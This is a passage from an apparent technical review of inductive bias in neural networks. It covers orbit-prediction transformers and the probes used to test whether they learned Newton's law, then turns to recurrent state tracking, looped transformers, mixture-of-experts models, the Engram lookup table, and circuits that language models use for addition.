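The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Repeating this step traces out Kepler's ellipse. The same law also covers two suns, whose pulls add up, so it is an explanatory relation. But both rules fit equally well when the data contain only planets with a single sun, so inductive bias influences which one a network learns.

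*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates the difference with two models of the angles at which Mars appears in the sky. Both predict with some success. Only the model with Kepler's ellipse built in also gives properties of the orbit, such as its eccentricity, and its assumptions already contain some of Kepler's insight.

### A transformer that predicts orbits but not forces

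In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence lists the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals. In the simulations, the planets don't pull on one another. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

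To test for Newton's law, the team fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet at each position. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the positions. The network's predictions at the other positions were poor.

They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 other systems and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to its predictions. For five random samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a check, they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that received the true state of each system and predicted forces from the two most similar training examples. This time the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

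A formula search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple one, and the result can then change from sample to sample. So the five formulas don't mean that the network contains five laws of gravity. But the check shows that the search would probably have found Newton's law if the predictions had followed it closely.

The task is also difficult because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network can't infer the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The search then returned m₁/eʳ, which falls with distance, as gravity does, but is still wrong.

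### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on a planet's state (its mass, relative position and velocity, and the mass of its sun). Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which checks whether a network treats inputs as alike when their underlying states are alike.

In its simplest form, the researchers assign a random label, 0 or 1, to every state. They fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences and record its answers for new sequences, then repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. The labels have no pattern except that sequences leading to the same state share one. The network's answers to new sequences therefore reveal which sequences it groups together. If m(x) is its answer for sequence x, the two measures are

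respecting state: the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same state

distinguishing state: 1 minus the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when they lead to different states

A network that always outputs 1 treats inputs with the same state identically but can't tell different states apart, so a high score on one measure means little without the other. Two different states also get the same random label half the time. The team therefore rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

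Because orbital states are continuous, the team used linear functions of the state as labels. They compared the network with a model that received the true state. The network's answers were similar for very different states and differed for very similar ones.

They also ran the probe on two tasks with distinct states. In the lattice task, a marker moves along a line of five positions, and each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. In the board game Othello, each token is a move and the state is the whole board. The comparison included two recurrent networks and two versions of Mamba, which also carries a running state from step to step. After training to predict the next token, every network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time.

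| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The transformer scored lowest on both lattice measures, which suggests that carrying a running state helps a model track position. On Othello, however, it was the best at respecting state and the second worst at distinguishing it, so no single ranking of architectures holds across both tasks. The scores also depend on the procedure, since using 500 labelled examples instead of 100 changed the transformer's Othello scores to 0.578 and 0.853.

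Vafa and colleagues report that the scores correlate with performance on three further Othello tasks, with absolute correlations from 0.46 to 0.97. One exception is the plain recurrent network, which distinguished boards best but was the least accurate of the trained networks on all three tasks. It judged which colour had more tiles with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the transformer.

The training objective may explain why networks with nearly perfect next-token predictions confuse different boards. Two boards with the same legal moves often require the same prediction, so confusing them adds little to the immediate loss. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for other pairs. An untrained transformer fine-tuned on the same labels scored 0.843 overall, so learning to predict moves had made the score worse.

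In a smaller test, the team gave three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 points in time and the strength of the force on it at ten of those points. The models had to fill in the remaining force values, but the prompt did not tell them that the values were forces. Within one orbit the masses are constant, so the force equals a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from its star, and one known value is enough to find that constant. Most of the answers for the five solar systems were poor. The test measured whether the models recognised the law in the numbers, not whether they could state it. Newer models have since replaced all three.

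### Coordinates as unrelated tokens

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins are about 0.014 astronomical units apart (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), but their embeddings start out as unrelated random vectors. As in modular addition, the network has to learn the order of the tokens from data, and here there are thousands of them.

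Liu and colleagues examined the original network's embeddings with a linear probe, a linear model that tests whether a quantity can be read from a network's internal values. The probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit mapped through the embeddings became four fuzzy clouds, which preserved the rough direction from the sun but little detail.

To see what improves this map, they trained small transformers on sine waves with D training tokens and V bins. The error of the map was approximately

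1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Halving the number of bins therefore divides the error by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Increasing the embedding size beyond eight dimensions hardly helped. But fewer bins also make predictions coarser, so the best number is intermediate and grows with the amount of data.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" because a network can't compute a force without accurate distances. This may be too strong, because the original network predicted positions very accurately. It must have distinguished nearby positions, perhaps in a form that a linear probe of the embeddings can't detect.

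Their preferred solution is to drop the tokens and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up when a network uses its own predictions as inputs, which could send a planet into the sun or off to infinity. They fixed it by adding random noise to the past positions during training:

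L = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ₊₁ − f(xᵢ + σεᵢ, …, x₀ + σε₀)‖²

Here f is the network, each ε is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. The network has to predict the true next position from slightly wrong inputs, so it learns to correct errors. With the best noise level, networks with continuous inputs beat those with tokens at every amount of data, even when the token networks used the best number of bins. Without noise, tokens could do better on large data sets, which would explain the earlier result.

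### Two past positions or a hundred

Even with these repairs, the network still did not learn Newton's law. Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, the number of past positions that attention can use. They probed the network's layers for the force and for properties of the ellipse, such as its length and width, and reported the highest R² from any layer.

| Past positions | Force | Properties of the ellipse |
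|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variation unexplained, which is 100 times the 0.1% left by an R² of 0.999. At intermediate context lengths, the networks became steadily more Keplerian as the context grew. The experiment kept the type of network and the training objective the same, so it is good evidence that context length affects which quantities a transformer computes.

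The high R² is weaker evidence that a short context makes training prefer the law. Kepler's equation has three unknown constants, so two positions aren't enough to fit an ellipse by geometry alone, but Newton's step needs exactly two. All the simulated suns also had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. A network that predicts accurately from two positions has to compute something close to the force, because the force determines how far the next position departs from a straight line. The high R² therefore partly follows from the network's accuracy.

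Longer contexts also gave better predictions, so the training objective favours the ellipse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being more robust to noise, and a rough calculation supports them. With σ = 0.1, the straight-line part of Newton's step has an error of about 0.22 in each coordinate. At distance 1, the sun's pull moves the planet by only 0.04 in one of their time steps, so the noise in two points almost hides it. Fitting a curve to 100 points averages out much of that noise. In the Markov-chain task, too, networks trained on few chains eventually switched from the general strategy to one that predicted better.

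A context of two positions thus seems to work mainly by preventing the model from fitting an ellipse. Three positions already make an ellipse possible, so the gradual change at intermediate lengths could partly reflect a real bias toward the other method. But an ellipse fitted to a few noisy, neighbouring points is inaccurate, which may explain the gradual change without any such bias.

The repair would also be hard to apply to the original data, where the sun's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times our sun's. Two positions aren't enough to infer this mass, so they can't determine the next position. A third position would make that possible, but three positions are also enough to fit an ellipse, so no context length would allow Newton's method while ruling out Kepler's.

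### Reading a force and using it

Liu and colleagues list their reliance on linear probes as a limitation. A probe tests whether a quantity can be read from inside a network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network could use it to learn a new task from few examples. The two tests can give different results.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the original orbit experiment, tokens included, and argue that fine-tuning destroyed the physics it was supposed to measure. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to one of its later layers. On 50 test sets with physical settings outside the training range, they obtained these correlations with the true force:

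| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The network had therefore computed something much closer to the force than the raw positions were. It did this without continuous inputs or a short context. The probe could read the force only approximately, with an average error of about 25%. After fine-tuning, the deeper layers represented speed and distance less well, but the masses remained readable. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every sun had the same mass.

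This explanation fits the experiment on our solar system better than the one on force strength. The fine-tuning data for force strength included thousands of suns with different masses, and the predictions still failed to follow Newton's law. The table's comparison is also uneven, because the probe's training data were more varied than the fine-tuning data.

A probe may also find a force in the network that the network doesn't use to make its prediction. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrate this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They built a model that represents the state perfectly, then added errors to its calculation of what happens next. A probe could still read the state perfectly no matter how large the errors were, but larger errors made the model less useful for controlling the cart. A stronger test for orbits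 would change the network's representation of the force and check whether the predicted path changes to match, much as Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies to test their account of modular addition.

The closest follow-up to the original transfer test is *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 orbits, then fine-tuned them with 25 correct forces per orbit. They scored each model by the cosine similarity between the predicted and true force directions. Across 16 combinations of planet and time interval, the plain transformer averaged 0.34 and the best version averaged 0.54. The best version predicted movements relative to the star and had an extra loss that made its internal representation change consistently as the planet moved. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without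 training the models further, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41.

These modest scores need some caution, partly because they come from one pretraining run of each version. A separate check used models trained from the start to predict forces. On one selected orbit, replacing every prediction with the model's average force raised the cosine from 0.37 to 0.39. Predictions can therefore get a score of this size without tracking how the force changes direction as the planet moves.

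Better forecasts did not reliably lead to better force predictions either. Training the plain transformer to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced its average forecasting error over five runs from 0.86 to 0.14. But after fine-tuning, its predicted force directions were no better, scoring 0.289 compared with 0.294 for the plain version.

Christou and colleagues also fitted linear probes for acceleration to several unchanged networks, and the probes did hardly better than predicting zero everywhere. This seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues found. Their network was trained on 100 times as many orbits, which may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different quantities and error measures.

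Christou and colleagues kept the tokens and the full context, so their results don't settle whether Liu and colleagues' fixes would help with transfer. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the transfer test on networks with continuous inputs and a context of two positions. Such networks would probably do well on orbits like those in training, because a new output layer could read the force almost directly. Changing the sun's mass or adding a second sun would be a harder test, because the function the networks learned applies to one sun of fixed mass at the origin.

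## Comparisons with other and modified architectures

In the orbit experiments, the context length and the form of the input affected what a transformer learned. Researchers have also kept the data the same and changed the network by replacing attention with recurrence, swapping the non-linear functions, applying the same layers several times, or adding weights that only store information. These changes often alter the number of weights or the amount of computation too, so the most useful comparisons hold at least one of these constant.

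### Recurrent networks and running totals

State tracking means keeping a record up to date as changes arrive, such as the position on a chessboard after each move. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, carried out more than 200,000 training runs to measure how much data it takes to learn. In their main task, a network adds a list of numbers modulo m. The state is the running total, so there are m possible states, and m = 2 gives parity. They used three formats, illustrated here with the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 modulo 5:

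- Answer only: the network reads the list and gives the final total, 0.
- Totals afterwards: it reads the whole list, then writes out the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.
- Totals alongside: it gives each running total as soon as it has read the corresponding number.

The team compared a six-layer transformer with an LSTM and a dense state-space model, a recurrent network that multiplies its state by a matrix chosen by the current input. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs solved new lists of the same lengths. These are the numbers of training lists needed with totals alongside and lists of mixed lengths:

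| Task | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, up to 5 bits | 27 | 4 | 3 |
| Parity, up to 30 bits | 11,700 | 2 | 1 |
| Modulo 5, up to 5 numbers | 671 | 153 | 24 |
| Modulo 5, up to 20 numbers | 2 million | 80 | 10 |
| Modulo 100, up to 5 numbers | 8 million | 13,300 | 16,100 |

A recurrent network can carry information forward only in its state, and it uses the same weights at every step, so every number in every list trains the same update rule. For parity, that rule has only four cases (two totals times two inputs), and a single long list can contain them all, which is why longer lists reduced the amount of data the recurrent networks needed. A transformer can look back at the whole list, so it doesn't have to compute each total from the one before.

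The advantage depends on the format. When the totals came after the list, the transformer needed 1,700 lists to learn addition modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers, while the LSTM needed 68,100 and the dense state-space model did not learn the task. In this format, a recurrent network has to remember the entire list, whereas a transformer can look up each number and its own previous total. When only the answer was given, the LSTM learned the parity of strings of up to 20 bits from 64 strings, but the transformer did not learn it. This agrees with the earlier finding that LSTMs, but not transformers, learned the parity of all 40 bits in a string.

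To test whether a network reuses what it learns at one length, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor:

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

Nₙ is the number of lists a separate network needs to learn length n alone, and N_joint is the number one network needs to learn all the lengths together. A κ above 1 means that training on one length helps with others. For addition modulo 5 with up to ten numbers, the transformer's κ was about 1 or lower in every format. It was lowest, at 0.28, with totals afterwards. In that format, the transformer could learn lists of exactly five or exactly ten numbers from about 30 examples, but it needed about 1,100 to learn all lengths from two to ten. One network for all lengths needed 3.6 times as much data as nine separate networks combined.

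One likely reason is that, in this format, the distance between a number and its running total depends on the length of the list. A transformer trained on one length can always attend the same distance back, which fails at other lengths. The recurrent networks had a κ well above 1 with answers only and with totals alongside, but only about 1 with totals afterwards. Mamba was much closer to the transformer than to the other recurrent networks. The pattern was the same when the networks combined permutations of five objects, where order matters.

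On lists twice as long as any in training, the transformer was at or near chance in every setting. With totals alongside, the recurrent networks were almost always perfect, although the LSTM often failed at large m when it trained on all the short lists first. Part of the transformer's failure may come from its GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each position and never trains the vectors for positions beyond the longest training list. Those untrained vectors can't explain the low sharing between lengths that were in the training data.

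The recurrent networks may also rely partly on a lookup table. There are m² different updates, one for each combination of total and next number. For lists of up to five numbers and m from 10 to 100, the dense state-space model needed between 1.5m² and 1.9m² training lists. Almost every update would appear in that many lists, so the network may have memorized the updates and reused them at every step. It would then apply the same procedure to lists of any length, but look up each new total instead of calculating it.

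Ebrahimi and colleagues varied only the learning rate and random seed in each search and stopped every run after 250,000 steps. Earlier experiments on grokking suggest that weight decay or longer training could lower some of the transformer's figures. The recurrent networks' advantage is specific to tasks with a running state. In tests by Vafa and colleagues, recurrent networks distinguished positions on a line better than a transformer did, but they did not outperform it on Othello.

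### Non-linear functions fitted to one task

Smaller changes can matter too. Apart from a few non-linear functions, a transformer is close to a linear model. The main non-linear functions are the softmax in attention and the activation function in the feed-forward layers, usually GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these standard choices suit every task.

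They replaced the functions with adjustable curves made of straight segments, and trained in two stages. In the first stage, they trained the weights on most of the data and the curves on a held-out part. Several networks with different random seeds shared the same curves, so the curves could not adapt to one network's weights. In the second stage, they froze the curves, discarded the weights and trained a new network from scratch. Only the shape of the curves carried over, so the curves acted as a new architecture with a bias learned from data.

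On four-digit addition and on short nested calculations modulo 7, the new networks learned two to three times faster than standard transformers. Standard transformers fitted the training data for the nested calculations, but only the new networks reached perfect accuracy on new problems. The new networks' results also varied less between random seeds, and on some tasks they lost less accuracy when made narrower.

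The team also tested length generalisation on copying, where the network repeats a sequence of tokens. They trained the weights on sequences of 2 to 10 tokens. A standard transformer failed completely on longer ones. ALiBi, an existing method that makes attention weaker with distance, worked on slightly longer sequences. Adding fitted curves to ALiBi raised accuracy further, including on sequences of 16 to 20 tokens, but did not solve the problem. The curves had some advantage in this comparison, because the team fitted them on sequences of up to 15 tokens. But the new network's weights were trained only on short sequences, so part of the difficulty must lie in the architecture.

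The curves transferred poorly between these tasks. Curves fitted to ordinary addition helped with addition of reversed numbers and vice versa, but many other combinations did worse than a standard transformer. This limits Goldblum and colleagues' argument that one general preference for compressible answers suits most real data. Copying and addition both have very short rules, yet different curves made each one easier to learn.

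On language, the gains were much smaller. The team trained networks of 12 sizes on simple children's stories. Fitted curves raised the accuracy of next-token predictions at 11 of those sizes, usually by less than one percentage point and at most by 2.4, and lowered it by 0.1 points at the other. Only changes to the feed-forward function helped. When the team started from softmax and let it change, it hardly moved, which suggests that softmax is already close to the best nearby choice. Curves that started from GeLU moved to a slightly better shape. The gains were relatively larger on computer code than on English.

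Curves fitted to one language or code data set worked about as well on the others. Teney and colleagues conclude that these data sets require similar skills. But the choice of curve made little difference on any of them, so the curves may have transferred well partly because language modelling is insensitive to this part of the design. The networks were also tiny by current standards. The results suggest that the transformer's bias suits many kinds of text but is far from the best available for the exact rules of arithmetic and copying.

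### Applying the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer with 12 layers applied twice has the weights of a 12-layer model and does the computation of a 24-layer one. This makes it possible to separate the effect of computation from that of storage. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained language models of up to a billion weights on 250 billion tokens and compared looped models with ordinary ones that matched them in either weights or computation. The table shows average scores in per cent:

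| Model | Factual recall | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Variable assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, applied once | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, applied twice | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, applied once | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, applied six times | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The last column covers tasks such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", where the model has to follow a chain of assignments. A model with four layers applied six times did better on these tasks than one with 24 separate layers, even though its layers had only a sixth as many weights. On factual recall, it closed only about half the gap between a four-layer model and the 24-layer model. Looped models also had higher perplexity than the 24-layer model. When Saunshi and colleagues compared looped and ordinary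 models at equal perplexity, the two kinds were about equally good at recall, but the looped models were better at reasoning.

Sharing weights need not weaken a model's memory. The team also trained a 24-layer model with separate weights and an extra loss term that pushed successive blocks of four layers to be similar. Its recall rose from 11.2 to 12.5, its score on maths problems from 29.3 to 36.4 and its score on variable assignment from 47.5 to 57.2, while its perplexity barely changed. The blocks reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. At 0.98, two weight vectors of equal length still differ by a fifth of that length, which leaves room for each block to store different information. A weaker version of the loss term lowered the score on variable assignment, so the benefit depends on the term's strength.

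Experiments with artificial data separate storing facts from using them more cleanly. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to memorise invented biographies. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per weight, so looping did not increase storage. They then tested nested arithmetic modulo 23, which requires few facts but many steps. On the longest expressions, with up to 24 operations, three layers applied once got 11.0% right and 12 separate layers got 34.8%. Three layers applied four times got 92.2%, with the same computation as the 12-layer model and a quarter of its layers. Six layers applied twice got only 35.1%, so the amount of sharing mattered. All the models had the same training budget, so the 12-layer model might have caught up with more training.

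Zhu and colleagues suggest that a looped model learns such tasks from less data because it has to learn a repeated step only once. An ordinary model has to learn the step separately in each layer that uses it. The recurrent networks had the same advantage in state tracking, except that they repeated the step along the input instead of through the layers.

Wang and colleagues' experiments on chaining facts provide a mechanism, since an ordinary transformer needed a second copy of a fact in its upper layers. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped models on a similar set of 40,000 facts. An eight-layer transformer again failed to combine facts that had appeared only individually in training. A four-layer block applied twice, which uses the same amount of computation, learned to do so, and applying it four times cut the training needed from about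 7,000 epochs to 2,000. The models first memorised their training examples, then learned to combine familiar pairs of facts in new ways, and only later combined facts they had seen only individually.

Kohli and colleagues also got some models to handle longer chains than those in training by adding loops at test time. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes their results as a staircase, in which longer chains require more loops. But too many loops made the answers worse. Zhu and colleagues saw the same problem in a 2.6-billion-weight language model trained with four loops. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, it scored 70.3% with three loops, 64.7% with four and 39.0% with eight. A fully general step would leave a finished answer unchanged, so these models have learned a procedure that works only near the number of loops used in training.

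Looping also has a price in ordinary prediction. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with the same number of layer applications but different amounts of sharing. They found that a looped model's loss matched that of an ordinary model with

N_once + r^0.46 × N_rec

weights, where N_once counts the weights used once, N_rec counts the weights in the looped block and r is the number of loops. An exponent of 1 would make each loop as useful as a new block of layers, and an exponent of 0 would make extra loops useless. With four loops, the shared weights count 1.9 times while their computation costs four times as much. A looped model with 410 million weights therefore performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, at the training cost of an ordinary one with a billion.

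This formula describes average loss on web text, which depends heavily on stored information, so it doesn't rule out better reasoning. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) compares a 12-layer model that could repeat each layer up to three times with a 36-layer model that used roughly the same computation. The 12-layer model predicted mathematical text better (1.69 bits per byte against 1.80, where lower is better) but was less accurate on commonsense questions (50.1% against 52.3%).

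### More weights without more computation

Mixture-of-experts models replace a feed-forward layer with many alternative ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can then have far more weights than it uses for any one token, whereas a looped model uses the same weights repeatedly.

If weights mainly store facts, models that add weights without adding computation should gain most on recall. *MoRE* (2026) supports this with a modified design that fits more weights into the same computation, which memorised more phone-book entries than a standard mixture of experts at every size tested. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained language models with fixed computing budgets and found that memorisation improved as the total number of weights grew. Among models with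 the same training loss, those that did more computation per token reasoned better. Reasoning also peaked at a particular ratio of training tokens to weights, so adding weights without adding data could improve recall but not reasoning.

But extra experts can also help with reasoning. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary model of 4.1 billion weights with a mixture of experts of 26.7 billion. Both used 3.8 billion weights per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The experts raised the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 33.0 to 48.8. The gain was larger on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the score rose from 35.5 to 58.4.

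These results don't contradict Nakamura and colleagues, who found that reasoning is best at a particular ratio of tokens to weights, not that more weights always harm it. Maths problems also require stored knowledge, such as the meanings of words and the results of simple sums. Unlike a plain lookup table, each expert computes a function of its input, so additional experts can hold additional rules. Comparing an ordinary model with a mixture of experts can't show whether the additional experts contribute stored knowledge or rules.

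### A separate table for common phrases

Engram, a module that Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in January 2026, adds weights that work much more like a lookup table. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, after merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple". A hash function, which is a fixed scrambling formula, turns each sequence into a row number in a large table. Different sequences can land on the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table, because two sequences are unlikely to collide in all eight. It then joins the vectors stored in the selected rows into one vector e.

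The stored vectors depend only on the last few tokens, which may be misleading in context. A gate therefore compares e with the network's current vector h, which already contains information from earlier in the text:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and d is the vector's dimension. Engram adds α W_V e to h, along with a small correction based on neighbouring positions. The gate tends to open at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" or "By the way", and it can stay nearly closed when the stored vector doesn't fit the context.

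To find the best balance between memory and experts, Cheng and colleagues moved weights from unused experts to the table while keeping the total number of weights and the computation per token fixed. The loss followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest with about 20% to 25% of the inactive weights in the table. In the larger of two sets of models, it fell from 1.725 without a table to 1.711 at that point. With about 60% in the table, the loss was roughly the same as without one. Beyond that, the model had too few experts, and a larger table could not make up for the lost computation.

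They then trained a model with 26.7 billion weights in which Engram replaced 17 of 72 experts in each layer. They compared it with the mixture of experts of the same size, again with 3.8 billion weights active per token and the same training data:

| Test | Experts only | Experts and Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
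| GSM8K (school maths) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but its results list 3.0 for MMLU and 3.4 for MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test. With either figure, the table for short phrases helped more with difficult reasoning than with the two tests of pure recall. The small gains on recall are less surprising given that the total number of weights did not change, so the table's storage replaced storage in the experts.

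Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gain to the table taking over work that the transformer's layers would otherwise do. An ordinary transformer has to rebuild the meaning of a fixed phrase from its parts. In an example they cite from earlier work, a model needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales". If a table supplies such meanings at the second layer, the remaining layers can be used for other computation. This explanation fits experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which removing common word pairs from feed-forward layers sometimes improved answers that depended on context.

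Several measurements support the first half of this explanation. When the team converted the vectors of early layers directly into predictions, these were closer to the model's final predictions with Engram than without it. For names of people and places, the vectors in the fifth layer of the model with Engram most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the model without it. In a smaller model with a single Engram module, the module helped most in the second layer and less as the team moved it deeper, where the network would already have rebuilt the phrases itself.

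The second half, that the freed layers produce the better reasoning, has less support. Similar vectors show that a layer has reached a similar stage, but they don't show what the later layers then do. Cheng and colleagues also found improvements on long texts, which they attribute to attention having fewer local phrases to deal with. On a task of following variables through a long text, Engram scored 87.2 and the other model 77.0, even when the team stopped Engram's training early so that both had the same loss. This makes it less likely that the gain comes only from Engram being a better predictor overall, but it doesn't show whether extra depth or freed attention is responsible. A more direct test would be to train Engram models with progressively fewer layers and find the point at which the reasoning gain disappears.

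When the team switched off Engram's output after training, the model kept only 29% of its original score on TriviaQA but between 81% and 93% on reading comprehension tests. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts. However, a model trained without Engram had nearly the same TriviaQA score as the intact Engram model, so experts and attention can also store the same kind of facts. The Engram model was also never trained with the module switched off, which may account for some of the loss.

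## What deployed language models show, and how far architecture explains it

Engram separates a lookup table from the rest of the network by design. In an ordinary language model, any such separation has to develop during training, and researchers have looked for it by studying how these models add small numbers.

### Three descriptions of addition

A model with billions of weights has ample room for a table of the answers to all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, which would take fewer than 40,000 weights at 2 bits per weight. The addition circuits researchers have found don't use such a table, although one of them contains a small table.

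Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, while a parallel path gets its last digit from the stored fact that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, and each entry serves 100 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

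Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a circuit without such a table in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. It resembles the rotation that small transformers learn for modular addition. GPT-J represents a number a by its place on a line and on four circles, with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each T]

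Here h(a) is the internal vector at the number's position in the prompt, and C is a matrix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the model. The description has nine components, one for the line and two for each circle. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Component | 36 | 59 | Sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
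| Circle of period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| Circle of period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| Circle of period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Last two digits are 95 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | Below 100 |

The largest circle alone would give the last two digits if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. On the circle of period 10 they are 36° apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. The line distinguishes numbers such as 95 and 195, which have the same angle on every circle.

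GPT-J spreads this work over its 28 layers. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the representations of 36 and 59 to the last position of the prompt. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into the representation of 95, and later ones convert that into scores for the possible answers. Attention mostly moves information here, and the feed-forward layers apply the rule, which is another counterexample to the idea that they only store facts.

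To check that the model uses the circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with a different first number, then replaced that number's internal vector with one rebuilt from the original number's nine components. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, while substituting the complete original vector raised it by 8.34. A general-purpose compression to nine dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. Circles fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect.

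The rule is imperfect in practice. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the 10,000 sums, and the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which also represents numbers on circles, solved 98.0%. The nine components explained other tasks less well. For multiplication by 1.5, the general-purpose compression did better than the nine components, so models probably also represent numbers in ways other than circles.

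*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models have no single method for arithmetic. It describes a "bag of heuristics", many separate feed-forward units that each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. For example, one unit in layer 30 raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers classify it partly as responding to results from 4 to 6. The right answer gets the highest score because more of these units raise its score than that of any other answer.

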